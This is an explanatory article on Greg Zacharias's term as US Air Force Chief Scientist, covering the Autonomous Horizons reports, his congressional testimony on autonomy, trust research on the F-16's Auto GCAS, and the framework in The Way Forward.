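# Greg Zacharias as US Air Force Chief Scientist, 2015–2018

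## The chief scientist's office and the autonomy work Zacharias inherited

Greg Zacharias is an American aerospace engineer who served as chief scientist of the United States Air Force from June 2015 to January 2018. The chief scientist advises the service's two leaders, the civilian Secretary and the uniformed Chief of Staff, on science and technology. Zacharias spent much of the term on autonomous systems, which are machines and programs that a person can give a task, its limits and its purpose without spelling out how to do it. The previous chief scientist, Mica Endsley, had just finished an Air Force report on the subject, *Autonomous Horizons* (2015). It is labeled Volume I because Endsley planned two more. Zacharias wrote a single sequel, *Autonomous Horizons: The Way Forward*, published in 2019.

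Zacharias took three degrees in aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the last a doctorate in 1977. In the 1970s he worked on the Space Shuttle as a second lieutenant at Johnson Space Center in Houston and wrote a master's thesis on a digital autopilot for it, according to *Zacharias Pays Back Air Force as Chief Scientist*, a profile by the satellite company Intelsat. In 1983 he co-founded Charles River Analytics, a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that builds software to support decisions. According to *Greg Zacharias*, a biography by the think tank ITIF, he also served eight years on the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, where he contributed to nine studies and chaired one on unmanned aircraft. He had reviewed programmes at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which runs most of the service's research,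 so he already knew the laboratory well when he became chief scientist.

The Air Force announced Zacharias's appointment on 21 May 2015. In Haux (2015), *AF assigns new chief scientist*, he identified autonomous systems as a technology with a potentially huge payoff but difficult problems of command, communications and cyber security. Air Force Times reported that his term would be two years, but he stayed for about two and a half. He served two Secretaries, Deborah Lee James and then Heather Wilson, and two Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Welsh and then General David Goldfein.

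### What the office can and cannot do

Such changes at the top matter more to a chief scientist than to most officials, because the post has almost no power of its own. The Air Force created it in 1950 for the physicist Louis Ridenour, whose committee had criticised much of the service for its lack of interest in science. The chief scientist has the standing of a three-star general but makes no decisions, controls no budget and has a staff of two, according to Air & Space Magazine's *How to Win Enemies and Influence Policy*. "You have authority over nothing," the MIT physicist Dan Hastings, chief scientist in the late 1990s, told the magazine. He attributed the post's influence to its direct access to the Chief and the Secretary, whom most colonels and junior generals never meet.

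Mark Lewis, who held the post from 2004 to 2008, called this "associative" authority. He explained in *Innovation in the USAF* (2014) that the formal power belongs to the Air Force's acquisition office and Air Force Materiel Command, AFRL's parent organisation, which make the research budget and the plans for buying equipment. A chief scientist therefore cannot order AFRL to start a project, move its money or buy an aircraft.

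The chief scientist's role is advisory. The current directive, the U.S. Air Force's *Chief Scientist Department of Air Force* (2025), which replaced one of April 2015, delegates none of the Secretary's authority to the post. It has the chief scientist advise on research strategy, the mix of projects and the budget, chair twice-yearly meetings of the service's research leaders, help define the Scientific Advisory Board's studies and represent Air Force science to outsiders. Chief scientists also testify to Congress and write long-range studies of their own, including Volume I.

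Advice of this kind has sometimes changed the laboratory's work. Lewis started a research effort at AFRL on a crack-resistant material made of glass fibre and aluminium. He also persuaded General Michael Moseley, then Chief of Staff, to change the control stations for unmanned aircraft, which used menus like those on a home computer. In the 1970s, Michael Yarymovych forecast that small computers would spread through every aircraft. The Air Force classified the study and shelved it for about twenty years, although by Yarymovych's account its argument still helped to justify a smaller fighter, the F-16. Most of these stories come from former chief scientists, who have reason to think well of the office. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Chief Scientists*, several of them objected to a plan to move the office away from the Secretary's corridor. But their account of the office's limits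 agrees with the directive, and they had nothing to gain by describing those limits.

### The autonomy agenda before June 2015

Five pieces of policy had set the direction for autonomy work by the time Zacharias took office. The earliest is *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. The task force found that the military was underusing autonomy it already had, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base when the radio link fails. It blamed poor design, uncoordinated research across the services and the rush to get unmanned systems into combat, where many crews first learned to use them. It also found that commanders and operators did not trust these systems to behave as intended.

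The Board also told the Pentagon to stop sorting machines by "levels of autonomy", scales that run from full human control to full machine control. The task force argued that these scales focus designers on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. They also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when at any moment a person may control some functions while the computer handles others. The Board wanted designers to decide openly how to divide mental tasks between person and machine, for each role in the chain of command and each phase of the mission, and to state the trade-offs of each choice. For example, a system optimized for expected situations tends to break down in unexpected ones.

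AFRL wrote its own autonomy strategy in 2013. In slides from April 2014, *Autonomy Strategy Part 2*, Jim Overholt and Kris Kearns, who led the laboratory's autonomy work, described its vision as "Intelligent machines seamlessly integrated with humans" to get the most from a mission in difficult and hostile conditions (Overholt and Kearns, 2014). Zacharias repeated that sentence word for word in testimony to Congress in November 2015 (U.S. Air Force, 2015), so the vision he presented was the laboratory's.

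In a companion talk, *AFRL Autonomy Transcript Part 2*, Kearns used a story about driving to explain what the laboratory wanted from a machine teammate. She is looking for an unfamiliar address, and in the last thousand feet the navigation screen reminds her to change the oil. A machine that could detect her stress would have delayed the reminder. Overholt added that too much trust in a machine may be more dangerous than too little.

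By March 2015 the Pentagon had a roadmap covering all the services. Bornstein (2015) introduced it in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* with the Defense Science Board's findings. The research priorities in the three documents are nearly the same, though matching the row on perception takes some judgement.

| Defense Science Board, 2012 | AFRL strategy, 2013 | Pentagon roadmap, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural interfaces and trusted collaboration | Human-machine teaming | Human interaction with autonomous systems |
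| Large-scale teaming of manned and unmanned systems | Coordinated teams of machines | Scalable teaming |
| Perception in a complex battle space | Operations in complex, contested environments | Machine perception and reasoning |
| Test and evaluation | Safe, effective systems in unanticipated conditions | Test, evaluation, validation and verification |

In 2014 the Air Force's leaders backed autonomy in *America's Air Force: A Call to the Future*, a thirty-year strategy that treated it as a source of advantage over future enemies. That November, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for what became the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain a military lead through new technology, concepts and organisation. The first two offsets had countered larger Soviet forces, with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and later with precision weapons, stealth aircraft and satellite navigation. It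 took some time to decide what the third would consist of, and slides that Zacharias showed in 2016 to the NDIA, an association of defence companies, listed it with three question marks.

Robert Work, the deputy secretary who led the effort, told a conference that human-machine collaboration and combat teaming kept coming up as a theme in recent Pentagon studies, according to *Pentagon Seeks Smarter Machines*. Inside Defense reported in 2016 that the Air Force research community's vision for autonomy had played a key role in the strategy. If so, much of the credit belongs to people who worked on that vision before Zacharias arrived, since it was at least two years old by then.

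### Endsley's argument in Volume I

Endsley, the first specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) to hold the post, signed Volume I on 1 June 2015. According to a notice at the front, its views are those of the chief scientist's office, which advises but does not make policy. Its argument is about design and draws on about four decades of research on automation, much of it in cockpits.

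Endsley used "automation" for systems that carry out only the actions their designers have programmed. An autonomous system can also pursue a broad order under conditions that nobody fully foresaw. The difference is one of degree, and she was willing to call autonomy "well-designed and highly capable automation". She therefore expected autonomous systems to have the same problems as earlier automation, which she grouped into five categories.

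The root problem is that software is brittle. It works well in the situations its programmers imagined, but a person has to step in for the rest. Adding code to cover more situations helps, but it also adds bugs and makes the system harder to understand and predict. In war, an enemy can also create conditions the designers never considered.

So a person has to stand by, which people do badly. Endsley's field was situation awareness, which she defined as perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Someone who only watches a machine loses situation awareness, because attention can fade after as little as thirty minutes, displays often give too little feedback, and a passive observer takes in less than someone doing the task. When the automation fails, the operator notices late and needs more time to work out what went wrong. Endsley attributed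 many aviation accidents to these delays.

Automation also does not reliably reduce the pilot's workload. It often cuts work in cruise, when there is little to do, and adds work during take-off and landing, which researchers call the "irony of automation". Some of the work changes from moving controls to working out what the computer is doing. When designers automate whatever is easy, the pilot is left with tasks that do not fit together.

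Endsley's finding on decision aids is probably the least expected of the five. A computer that recommends a course of action can slow a decision down, because people take time to weigh the recommendation against their own judgement. When the recommendation is wrong, it also makes them more likely to err. Aids that criticise a plan after the person has made it do much better. The computer runs quick simulations of the plan and points out where it might fail, and because this happens after the person's first choice, it can't bias that choice. Endsley based this comparison on a single experimental study of flight planning from 1994, so the finding is promising but not established.

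The last difficulty is trust. Operators need calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is at a particular task in a particular situation. Operators become complacent if they trust a system too much, and leave a good tool unused if they trust it too little. Calibration is hard partly because trust falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly, and partly because trust depends on the operator's workload and self-confidence, which have nothing to do with how good the machine is.

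Endsley's remedy was flexible autonomy, in which control of a task, a subsystem or a whole vehicle passes back and forth between the airman and the machine as circumstances change. The levels of autonomy range from the person doing everything to the machine acting alone. In between, the machine may carry out actions the person has chosen, combine data into a picture of the situation, rank options, or run a function under supervision. The airman normally decides when to hand over control, based on how far the machine can be trusted with the task, whether anyone can check its work as it goes, how serious a mistake would be, how much the mission needs the machine's abilities and how easy it is to work with. The machine takes over without being asked only when the person is incapacitated, there is no time, or disaster is imminent.

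The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), already in service on the F-16 fighter, is the extreme case. It continuously checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and projects possible escape paths. If the pilot has not reacted by the last possible instant, it takes control, flies the recovery, levels the wings and returns control to the pilot. This protects pilots who have blacked out and cannot respond to a warning.

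The example also shows a weakness in the scheme. Endsley classed Auto GCAS as full autonomy, which she defined as control without human guidance or the ability of a human to intervene, yet shortly afterwards she asked for a manual override in exactly such emergencies. Elsewhere she listed automatic recovery from ground collisions as an example of plain automation. Her levels measure who has control, and even a fairly simple program can have full control. The Defense Science Board had wanted to abandon such scales. Endsley kept them but applied them to each function separately and let the levels change during a mission. This addresses the Board's objection to fixing one level for an entire mission, but not its view that discrete levels are themselves misleading.

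Passing control between a person and a machine works only if both have the same understanding of the situation. Endsley gave the example of a pilot who wants to abandon a landing and go around while the automation is still landing the plane. To prevent this, person and machine must keep each other informed of their goals, who is doing which task, what each has decided and how the work is going. Sharing raw data is not enough, because they can interpret it differently. In her guidelines, Endsley advised designers to improve the display before adding any autonomy, to automate at the lowest level that does the job, and to avoid human-like faces and glib conversation, which lead people to overestimate what a system can do.

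The strength of this argument depends on whether machines stay imperfect. The studies behind it mostly concern older and simpler systems than those Endsley was planning for, and she wrote only that she anticipated similar problems in the newer ones. But she also argued that someone will always have to understand what a machine is doing, because commanders must set its goals, judge its results and coordinate it with other forces. That reason would apply even to a machine robust enough to need no one standing by.

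Endsley saw more problems with machines that learn. They might overcome brittleness, since nobody has to foresee every case, but often even their developers do not fully understand how they will behave, and she judged existing testing methods generally insufficient for them. If each aircraft keeps learning in service, two of the same type may behave differently, and airmen will struggle to predict either. If engineers freeze the software after training, it may become brittle again. She left the engineering of machine intelligence to the next volume, which fell to Zacharias.

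## What Zacharias told Congress, the press and the public

Zacharias gave his fullest public account of autonomy on 19 November 2015, five months into the job, in testimony to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. The members had asked how the Air Force was carrying out the Defense Science Board's 2012 recommendations, so most of his written statement, *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (Zacharias, 2015), is a progress report on programmes that other people had started. He concentrated on the recommendation closest to his own job, a research effort shared among the services in four areas. He declined to comment on two of the Board's six recommendations, on buying software and tracking enemy systems, because they belonged to other offices.

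### The four research areas

The first area was machine perception and reasoning, where Zacharias drew attention to software that doesn't control a vehicle. In the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (2016), he distinguished this "autonomy at rest" from the "autonomy in motion" of drones and driverless cars. He credited both phrases to Craig Fields, a former director of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. A self-flying aircraft needs sensors, a computer that decides what to do, and controls that move it. The same kind of decision-making software can help people plan if engineers put it in a command centre and feed it satellite images or reports. Zacharias told the members that the real advances were happening in this software, and that using one module in several systems might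 also save on testing.

His example was a mock intelligence cell at AFRL, where researchers tried out tools for analysts. One tool extracted coordinates from chat messages and another helped with reports. Zacharias wrote that they reduced airmen's workload, but gave no measurements. He had firmer results from cyber defence. AFRL was helping DARPA run the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the qualifying round of June 2015, the entrants could repair almost all the vulnerable software in the test and patched most of the flaws within the first two hours of the 24-hour contest. This was a stronger result than any he reported for vehicles, though the contest used a prepared set of targets.

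In the second area, human-machine collaboration, AFRL led a project called IMPACT. Operators direct unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats by calling "plays", as a coach does, and the software works out the details. IMPACT was one of seven projects in a Pentagon scheme worth $15 million a year for three years, and the only one AFRL led.

The third area was teams of autonomous systems. AFRL's near-term goal was the joint control of six or fewer machines, and large swarms were much further off. It was also collecting proposals for an "attritable" strike drone, one cheap enough to lose. In written answers after the hearing, Zacharias said AFRL aimed to award a contract in January 2016, with a first flight 24 months later. He also expected policy difficulties, because the Air Force would have to buy such aircraft almost as consumables, with little maintenance, and rethink how it certifies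 them as airworthy.

The fourth area was testing and verification, where the Air Force was supporting a 20-month study of how test facilities would have to change. The Georgia Institute of Technology was leading the study, with a final report due by January 2016.

James Langevin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether the Air Force had received any orders on autonomy under the Third Offset Strategy. Zacharias replied that it had received no official guidance so far. He did not expect the recommendations of the Pentagon planning study behind the strategy to require "significant changes to existing programs".

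### Auto GCAS and how pilots came to trust it

Zacharias's best evidence that airmen would accept autonomy was Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 away from the ground when the pilot does not. By the time of the hearing, it had saved two pilots and their aircraft. Both rescues came within four months of September 2014, when the Air Force began installing the system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two other F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014 when they flew into the sea or the ground.

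Auto GCAS had taken three decades to get that far. Niedober, Ho and colleagues traced it back to 1984 in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (2014). Its designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the ground. Putting ground avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and they had switched off earlier warning systems that gave too many false alarms.

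In 1997, the engineers ran flight tests to find out what pilots would count as interference. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and then rated their anxiety. An automatic recovery did not bother them if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still miss the ground. That 1.5-second margin therefore had to cover every error in the terrain map, the aircraft's position and the predicted recovery. The recovery pulls five times the force of gravity. In later AFRL tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.

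Lachance (2015) reported in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* that Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led the two-year trust study that Zacharias cited, which ran from 2012 to 2014. Ho's team asked engineers and test pilots how much automation they would be comfortable with in Auto GCAS. In total, 80% of the 15 engineers and 65% of the pilots chose a system that does the whole job and then tells the pilot what it did.

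Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it rarely gave false alarms. The pilots also knew it was reliable (its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of past crashes of this kind), and they had trained to fly the same recovery maneuver themselves. Two arrows on the head-up display also helped, because they move toward each other as a recovery approaches and let the pilot anticipate it. Lyons and colleagues warned that the arrows and the system's good record might lead pilots to fly more aggressively.

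Test pilots know a system far better than its everyday users do, so the follow-up with ordinary F-16 pilots was a harder test. AFRL planned it as a four-year study, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarised three yearly rounds. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

| Round | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Activation rate | Trust |
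|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| Year 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| Year 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early faults had made them unsure about it. Some units flew with it switched off. Stories of rescues then spread, and a video of one that saved a student pilot became "kind of legendary". Pilots also became familiar with the recovery by learning to trigger it themselves in training. They complained more about unwanted activations in the second year, but by the third a fix was coming.

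These results mostly support Zacharias. The upward trend is probably real, although each round reached fewer pilots and Lyons's slides give overall judgements instead of scores. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) described the first year more favourably, reporting that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. The two accounts are compatible, since moderate trust is a reasonable response to a new system with early faults. Ho and colleagues were also surprised to find that the arrows could change how pilots fly. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing, in which an aircraft dives to fire at targets on the ground. That may be a sensible use of a good display, but it is close to the behaviour Lyons and colleagues had worried about.

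Zacharias told the committee that the lessons would apply to the F-35, to a system for avoiding mid-air collisions and eventually to drones that fly beside fighters. The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The comparison is weaker for most other kinds of autonomy. Auto GCAS does one thing, the same way each time, and anyone who watches the video can see its successes. A program that ranks intelligence reports or learns new tactics has none of these advantages.

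### Why autonomous systems are hard to test

Auto GCAS was also comparatively easy to test, because the engineers could define success in advance. Zacharias gave the committee four reasons more capable systems would be harder to test.

One problem for testers is that a complex program can show "emergent" behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises from how its parts interact. Testers cannot run the program under all foreseeable conditions, so some of this behaviour may first appear in service. Another problem is the number of possible combinations of inputs. An autonomous system reacts to its sensors, its communications links and its surroundings. Twenty inputs with ten possible values each give 10^20 combinations, too many to specify, let alone test.

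Testing is also harder when a machine has to work with an operator, because testers have to put a real operator in the trial, and people work in real time. A computer can simulate thousands of flights overnight, but a crew cannot fly that many, so the tests that matter most for teaming are also the ones the Air Force can run least often. A system that learns will also keep changing in service after it has passed its tests, so testers may have to examine and certify it again.

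Zacharias's main answer was to keep testing a system for as long as it is in use, instead of only before it enters service. The Pentagon's working group on the subject had adopted this "continuous/life cycle approach". AFRL was also developing ways to check a design's requirements for gaps and contradictions before anyone builds it.

A second idea was to license an autonomous system much as the Air Force licenses a pilot. Examiners infer from a pilot's record of training and supervised flights that the pilot will cope with emergencies they haven't tested. The Georgia Tech study was looking at whether a licence based on a system's record could replace certification. The weakness is that examiners know from long experience how people's skills carry over from one situation to another, but they have no such experience with machines, which can do well on a thousand cases and fail on one that looks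 much the same to a person.

AFRL was also working on checks that run while the system operates, to confirm that it is still behaving safely. These address the problem of learning most directly, because they do not require anyone to predict how learning will change the system. But someone must still define safe behaviour precisely enough for a program to recognise it, which is fairly easy for height above the ground and much harder for a choice of target. All of these were research projects in 2015, and Zacharias did not present any of them as a solution.

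### Lasers, hypersonics and video

Zacharias covered a wider range of subjects in interviews. He told Defense News in February 2016 that he was working on five "game-changing technologies": hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound), directed energy (lasers and high-powered microwaves), remotely piloted aircraft, nanotechnology and autonomy. AFCEA's *Balancing Air Technology Needs Today and Tomorrow*, an interview from early in his term, shows that the list was the Air Force's own. Six of the sixteen Defense News questions dealt with autonomy, drones and their security, and another six with hypersonics, lasers and nanotechnology.

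Zacharias argued for lasers on cost. An aircraft could answer an enemy's expensive missile with a cheap pulse of power, and it would not run out of ammunition. The Air Force was looking at a laser pod to protect fighters and a separate weapon for the C-130 transport to use against ground targets. He also looked forward to nanotechnology materials that could form an aircraft's structure and serve as its antennas and sensors.

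Hypersonics was in a worse state. Russia and China had both tested hypersonic missiles in April 2016. On 17 May, Zacharias told the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, that he knew of no date for an American test. The last had been in May 2013. He blamed priorities, budgets and a shortage of wind tunnels, according to DSIAC's *Air Force Chief Scientist* (2016). Joint Base San Antonio reported that he later spoke of "a real sense of urgency" at a meeting on hypersonics that the acting Secretary had ordered.

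Zacharias discussed automated video analysis more often than any other use of autonomy. Air Force analysts watched drone video themselves, and he thought machine vision could take over much of the work. He told Defense News that the crews who studied radar data aboard the service's JSTARS surveillance aircraft were "guaranteed to go away in the future". In Defense One's *Air Force Chief Scientist confirms F-35 will include artificial intelligence* (2017), he said a smarter processor on the drone would also save bandwidth. Instead of sending video constantly, the drone would send only an alert that it had seen something half a minute earlier, along with the relevant footage.

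In the same interview he called autonomous flight "effectively a solved problem" and said robots on the ground were much harder. At the 2015 hearing Frank Kelley, the Navy's official for unmanned systems, had said that autonomy was not a solved problem, "despite the claims of some". Zacharias, however, meant only getting an aircraft from one place to another. He said the open question was how it would react to its surroundings and to a threat. He also thought human pilots were still better at perception, since a pilot might know at once that the engines were out while a computer worked through a checklist.

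Zacharias was also listed as a speaker at ITIF's tenth-anniversary conference on 14 June 2016, which had investment in the American economy as its theme. The listing includes no account of his remarks.

### Lethal force and human control

Zacharias said little about lethal force, and usually only when someone asked. At the hearing, Langevin asked how the chain of command would work as systems became more autonomous, particularly lethal ones. Zacharias called the question "a little out of my scope" and answered it as an engineer. He said designers should build systems that can detect when they are beyond their limits and explain their behavior, even if that reduced performance somewhat, and that people should train with them as a team. Kelley went further, saying that a commander would be accountable for how the systems were used and that the services had a moral duty to develop an ethical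 and legal framework along with the technology.

Asked about killer robots at his Mitchell Institute talk, Zacharias said of the concern, "I don't want to downgrade it", but he took the robots that kept falling over in a recent DARPA contest as a sign that the Terminator was a long way off. He expected most of the benefit to come from "non-killer" uses such as decision aids, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force looking at autonomous systems to aid war fighters* (2016). He also said that a robot in an Amazon warehouse can bump into a forklift without much harm, while mistakes in war can kill bystanders. He thought policy would probably follow the technology, as it was doing with driverless cars.

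Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Building Skynet* paraphrased Zacharias as saying that the Pentagon was writing rules to ensure human control over the release of weapons. Warrior Maven's *Air Force scientist drones get more weapons*, an interview in circulation by April 2017, similarly paraphrased him as saying that Pentagon doctrine requires a human in the loop for lethal force, except perhaps for defence against an attack that leaves only milliseconds to respond. If these paraphrases are accurate, he overstated the rules. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for each use of force, as someone who worked on the revision explained in War on the Rocks.

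His own slides from 2016 are vaguer. According to the U.S. Air Force, he put the "human in ultimate control" in them, able to oversee a system and change its behaviour, and warned of "high-regret actions" in uncertain conditions. On the risks of AI more generally, he spoke about hacking and about operators who grow complacent or trust a machine too much. He told AFCEA that the more freedom a system has to act on its own reasoning, the more its owners must worry about cyber attacks, and he wanted one embedded system to watch another for strange behaviour. In these talks and interviews he did not discuss whether people could lose control of much more capable machines.

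### The promised sequels

Zacharias told Congress that he would publish two more volumes of *Autonomous Horizons* during his term. Volume II would cover the technologies that give a machine perception and intelligence. Volume III would cover the supporting infrastructure such machines need, including cyber security, communications, and command and control. He expected the two volumes to provide "detailed road maps" for research and demonstrations.

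Zacharias told AFCEA that he wanted Volume II to set out a common framework so that researchers could combine their work. He said that a researcher who builds software to spot targets may need it to communicate with an operator, and should not have to work on language processing when someone else in the laboratory already does.

He told AFCEA that Volume II would appear in June 2016 and Volume III in June 2017. By the Mitchell Institute talk in May 2016, the date for Volume II had moved to late summer, while Volume III was still due in 2017. Neither had been published when Zacharias left office in January 2018. *The Way Forward* appeared fourteen months later, with two co-authors from AFRL and one from the Air Force Institute of Technology.

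## The framework for autonomous systems in The Way Forward

*The Way Forward*, which the U.S. Air Force published in March 2019, is mainly a specification. Zacharias wanted to show senior leaders what autonomous systems could do for them and to give researchers a common plan for building such systems. Besides his three co-authors, he thanked 29 contributors, most of them at AFRL. They included Kris Kearns, who had presented the laboratory's autonomy strategy in 2014, and Joe Lyons, who had studied pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. Like Volume I, the book carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily those of the Air Force.

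### A working definition

*The Way Forward* starts from how a supervisor deals with a capable subordinate rather than from a formal definition of autonomy, because Zacharias thought past attempts to define it had met with mixed success. People should be able to tell a system what to do (the goal), what not to do (the rules of engagement) and perhaps why (the commander's intent), without having to tell it how to do the job or how to cope when a part fails or an enemy does something unexpected.

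The working definition describes how people should be able to use a machine and leaves open how the machine works inside. It is hard to reconcile with a later passage, where Zacharias wrote that an autonomous agent effectively "owns" its goals. He explained that a thermostat does not qualify because a person sets the temperature. But under the working definition, a person also sets an autonomous system's goal. The two statements agree only if owning a goal means working out the smaller goals needed to reach it, such as picking a route or asking another machine for help.

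A definition like this gives engineers little guidance on what to build, so Zacharias listed the behaviour he wanted under three headings: proficiency, trust and flexibility.

### Proficiency

Each of the four properties of proficiency addresses a failing that Zacharias saw in existing automation. Situated agency means that a system senses its surroundings, assesses them, decides, acts and then senses the result. Many automated systems do this poorly. An old thermostat, for example, reacts only to temperature, while a newer one also detects whether anyone is in the room.

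Adaptive cognition is the ability to switch between ways of solving a problem. Designers usually build in only one, which helps make software brittle. *The Way Forward* illustrates adaptive cognition with a Boston Dynamics video from February 2018, in which a dog-like robot meets a closed door and a second robot, which has an arm, opens it. Zacharias thought people were almost certainly directing both robots, but he imagined them acting without human control. In that scenario, the first robot cannot get out, so it sets a smaller goal of opening the door. It has no arm, so it then sets the goal of fetching help. If the helper's battery dies, setting more small goals will not work. The robot has to restate its original goal as leaving the room by any exit, a kind of rethinking that people also find hard.

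A system with many methods also needs a way to choose among them. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, used more than 100 techniques to analyse language and to find and score possible answers. A selector trained on known answers then picked one. Zacharias thought future systems would also need some metacognition, the ability to monitor their own reasoning and notice when it is not making progress. He speculated that machine consciousness might be a route to this, though one theory he drew on predicts that conventional computers will have no experience like a person's.

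Multiagent emergence is the ability of several systems to produce group behaviour that nobody programmed into any one of them. A bird flying behind and to one side of another gets some lift from the leader's wingbeat, and it prefers a clear view ahead. If every bird looks for a place that offers both, the flock forms a wedge without any plan. Engineers have produced similar formations by giving robots rules for heading to a place, keeping a distance from other robots, staying with the group and avoiding obstacles. Such a group keeps working when some robots fail, and it may handle problems its designers never considered.

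In experiential learning, a system measures its own performance and adjusts itself to improve. Zacharias contrasted most automation, which stays as its programmers wrote it, with Tesla's cars, which share what one of them learns with all the others. He also acknowledged that learned systems have faults. For example, certain kinds of noise in a picture can make an image classifier mislabel an object that a person still recognises.

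### Trust

Zacharias argued that proficiency alone would not get these systems into use, because a failure in war can kill people, while one in a warehouse may only mean a dropped pallet. *The Way Forward* describes several cases of people trusting automation too much. In one, a DC-10 airliner touched down halfway along a runway at Kennedy Airport, about 50 knots too fast. The automatic throttle was probably faulty, and the crew, who apparently were not watching the airspeed, never noticed.

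One of the four tenets of trust he proposed, cognitive congruence and transparency, is that a system should approach a problem as a skilled person would. Someone who meets a traffic jam on the way to work concludes that they will be late, and a machine with the same understanding of the context would conclude the same. Whether or not designers can achieve this, people should be able to trace how the system reached its decision. Yann LeCun, then leading AI research at Facebook, had dismissed this need in most cases, asking how important it is to be able to interpret one's taxi driver. Zacharias replied in a footnote that it matters when the driver goes to the wrong airport. But he also warned that a screen full of a machine's calculations can hide the few facts an operator needs.

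Both the person and the machine need situation awareness, which covers the surroundings, the mission, their own condition and their partner's. This leads to a regress, because the pilot's awareness of the machine has to include the machine's awareness of the pilot, which includes the pilot's awareness of the machine, and so on. Zacharias expected practical systems to stop after one step.

Human-systems integration mostly concerns the design of displays and controls. For example, AFRL's software for directing drones by calling plays lets an operator decide how much to delegate, from steering one vehicle by hand to specifying only the type of play and the location.

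Joint training lets people and machines learn each other's habits and limits. Zacharias cited a review of 51 studies of human teams, which found that workshops, simulation exercises and discussions after a mission improved teamwork, while classroom teaching did not. He ruled out workshops and discussions because machines could not yet hold a good enough conversation, which left simulation. That reasoning is now dated, because current language models can discuss a plan or a mistake in ordinary language, although their explanations may not be accurate.

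### Flexibility and the case of Auto GCAS

For Zacharias, flexibility is what truly defines autonomous behaviour. He described three principles of it and traced each to the properties of proficiency.

| Principle | What the system can do | Properties it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Task flexibility | Change its task or goal as the mission and situation change | Situated agency, experiential learning |
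| Peer flexibility | Act as a subordinate, equal or supervisor to people and other machines | Situated agency, multiagent emergence, experiential learning |
| Cognitive flexibility | Change how it carries out a task, at once or over time | Situated agency, adaptive cognition, experiential learning |

Trust also makes a machine more flexible, because people allow it a wider range of tasks, roles and methods as they come to trust it. A proficient machine that nobody trusts would stay inflexible in practice.

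*The Way Forward* uses Auto GCAS as its example of peer flexibility. While an F-16 is flying safely, the system is subordinate to the pilot. If it detects an imminent collision and the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft to safety. The system becomes subordinate again once the pilot takes over.

Auto GCAS has only some of the other properties in the scheme. It has situated agency, since it tracks the aircraft against the ground and acts through the flight controls. It also does well on trust, as the later surveys of F-16 pilots found. But it uses one method for one task, works alone and does not learn. Zacharias wanted a machine to take part in negotiating any change of role, whereas Auto GCAS changes role when a calculation crosses a threshold. Its engineers also specified exactly how it does the job, so it is hardly autonomous by the working definition. A machine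 can evidently change role without most of the properties in the table. In this case, peer flexibility measures who has control, as Endsley's levels of autonomy did.

### A common architecture

Zacharias counted six research communities working on parts of the problem: robotics, cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cognitive psychology, neuroscience and two schools of AI. "Hard" AI reasons with symbols and explicit rules, while "soft" AI includes neural networks, which learn from examples, and probabilistic methods. The communities used different terms for similar ideas, and many military projects ended as one-off prototypes. Zacharias responded with the common framework he had promised early in his term, which he hoped would eventually lead to a "science of autonomy".

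The example architecture in *The Way Forward* is a loop. One stage combines data from sensors and databases, and the next assesses the situation and decides what to do. Other components carry out the decision, and their actions change what the sensors detect. People can inspect the stages between sensing and acting through an interface. A learning layer adjusts these stages, and a store of knowledge about the mission or vehicle supports them.

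Engineers could build each stage with rules, a neural network or both. Zacharias left the choice open so that they could design the structure while the techniques were still improving. Neither kind of AI was good enough alone. Rule-based programs take a lot of work to write and are brittle, and people struggle to see why a neural network reaches an answer. Zacharias thought the two schools would probably converge, and he cited the software engineer Grady Booch, who wanted hybrids.

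The architecture is less neutral than this suggests, because a chain of separate functions suits software that people write piece by piece. In a neural network, nobody may know what a given layer does until training ends, and perhaps not even then. Zacharias acknowledged this difficulty, and also that the example does not show how a system sets goals or switches between them. The second gap is serious because task flexibility means changing goals.

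Large language models are strong evidence against a prediction in the proficiency chapter of *The Way Forward* that ever deeper neural networks with the same types of layer will not lead to a cognitively flexible system. These models consist mostly of one kind of layer repeated many times, and they now move between very different tasks and try another method when one fails.

### What changed from Volume I

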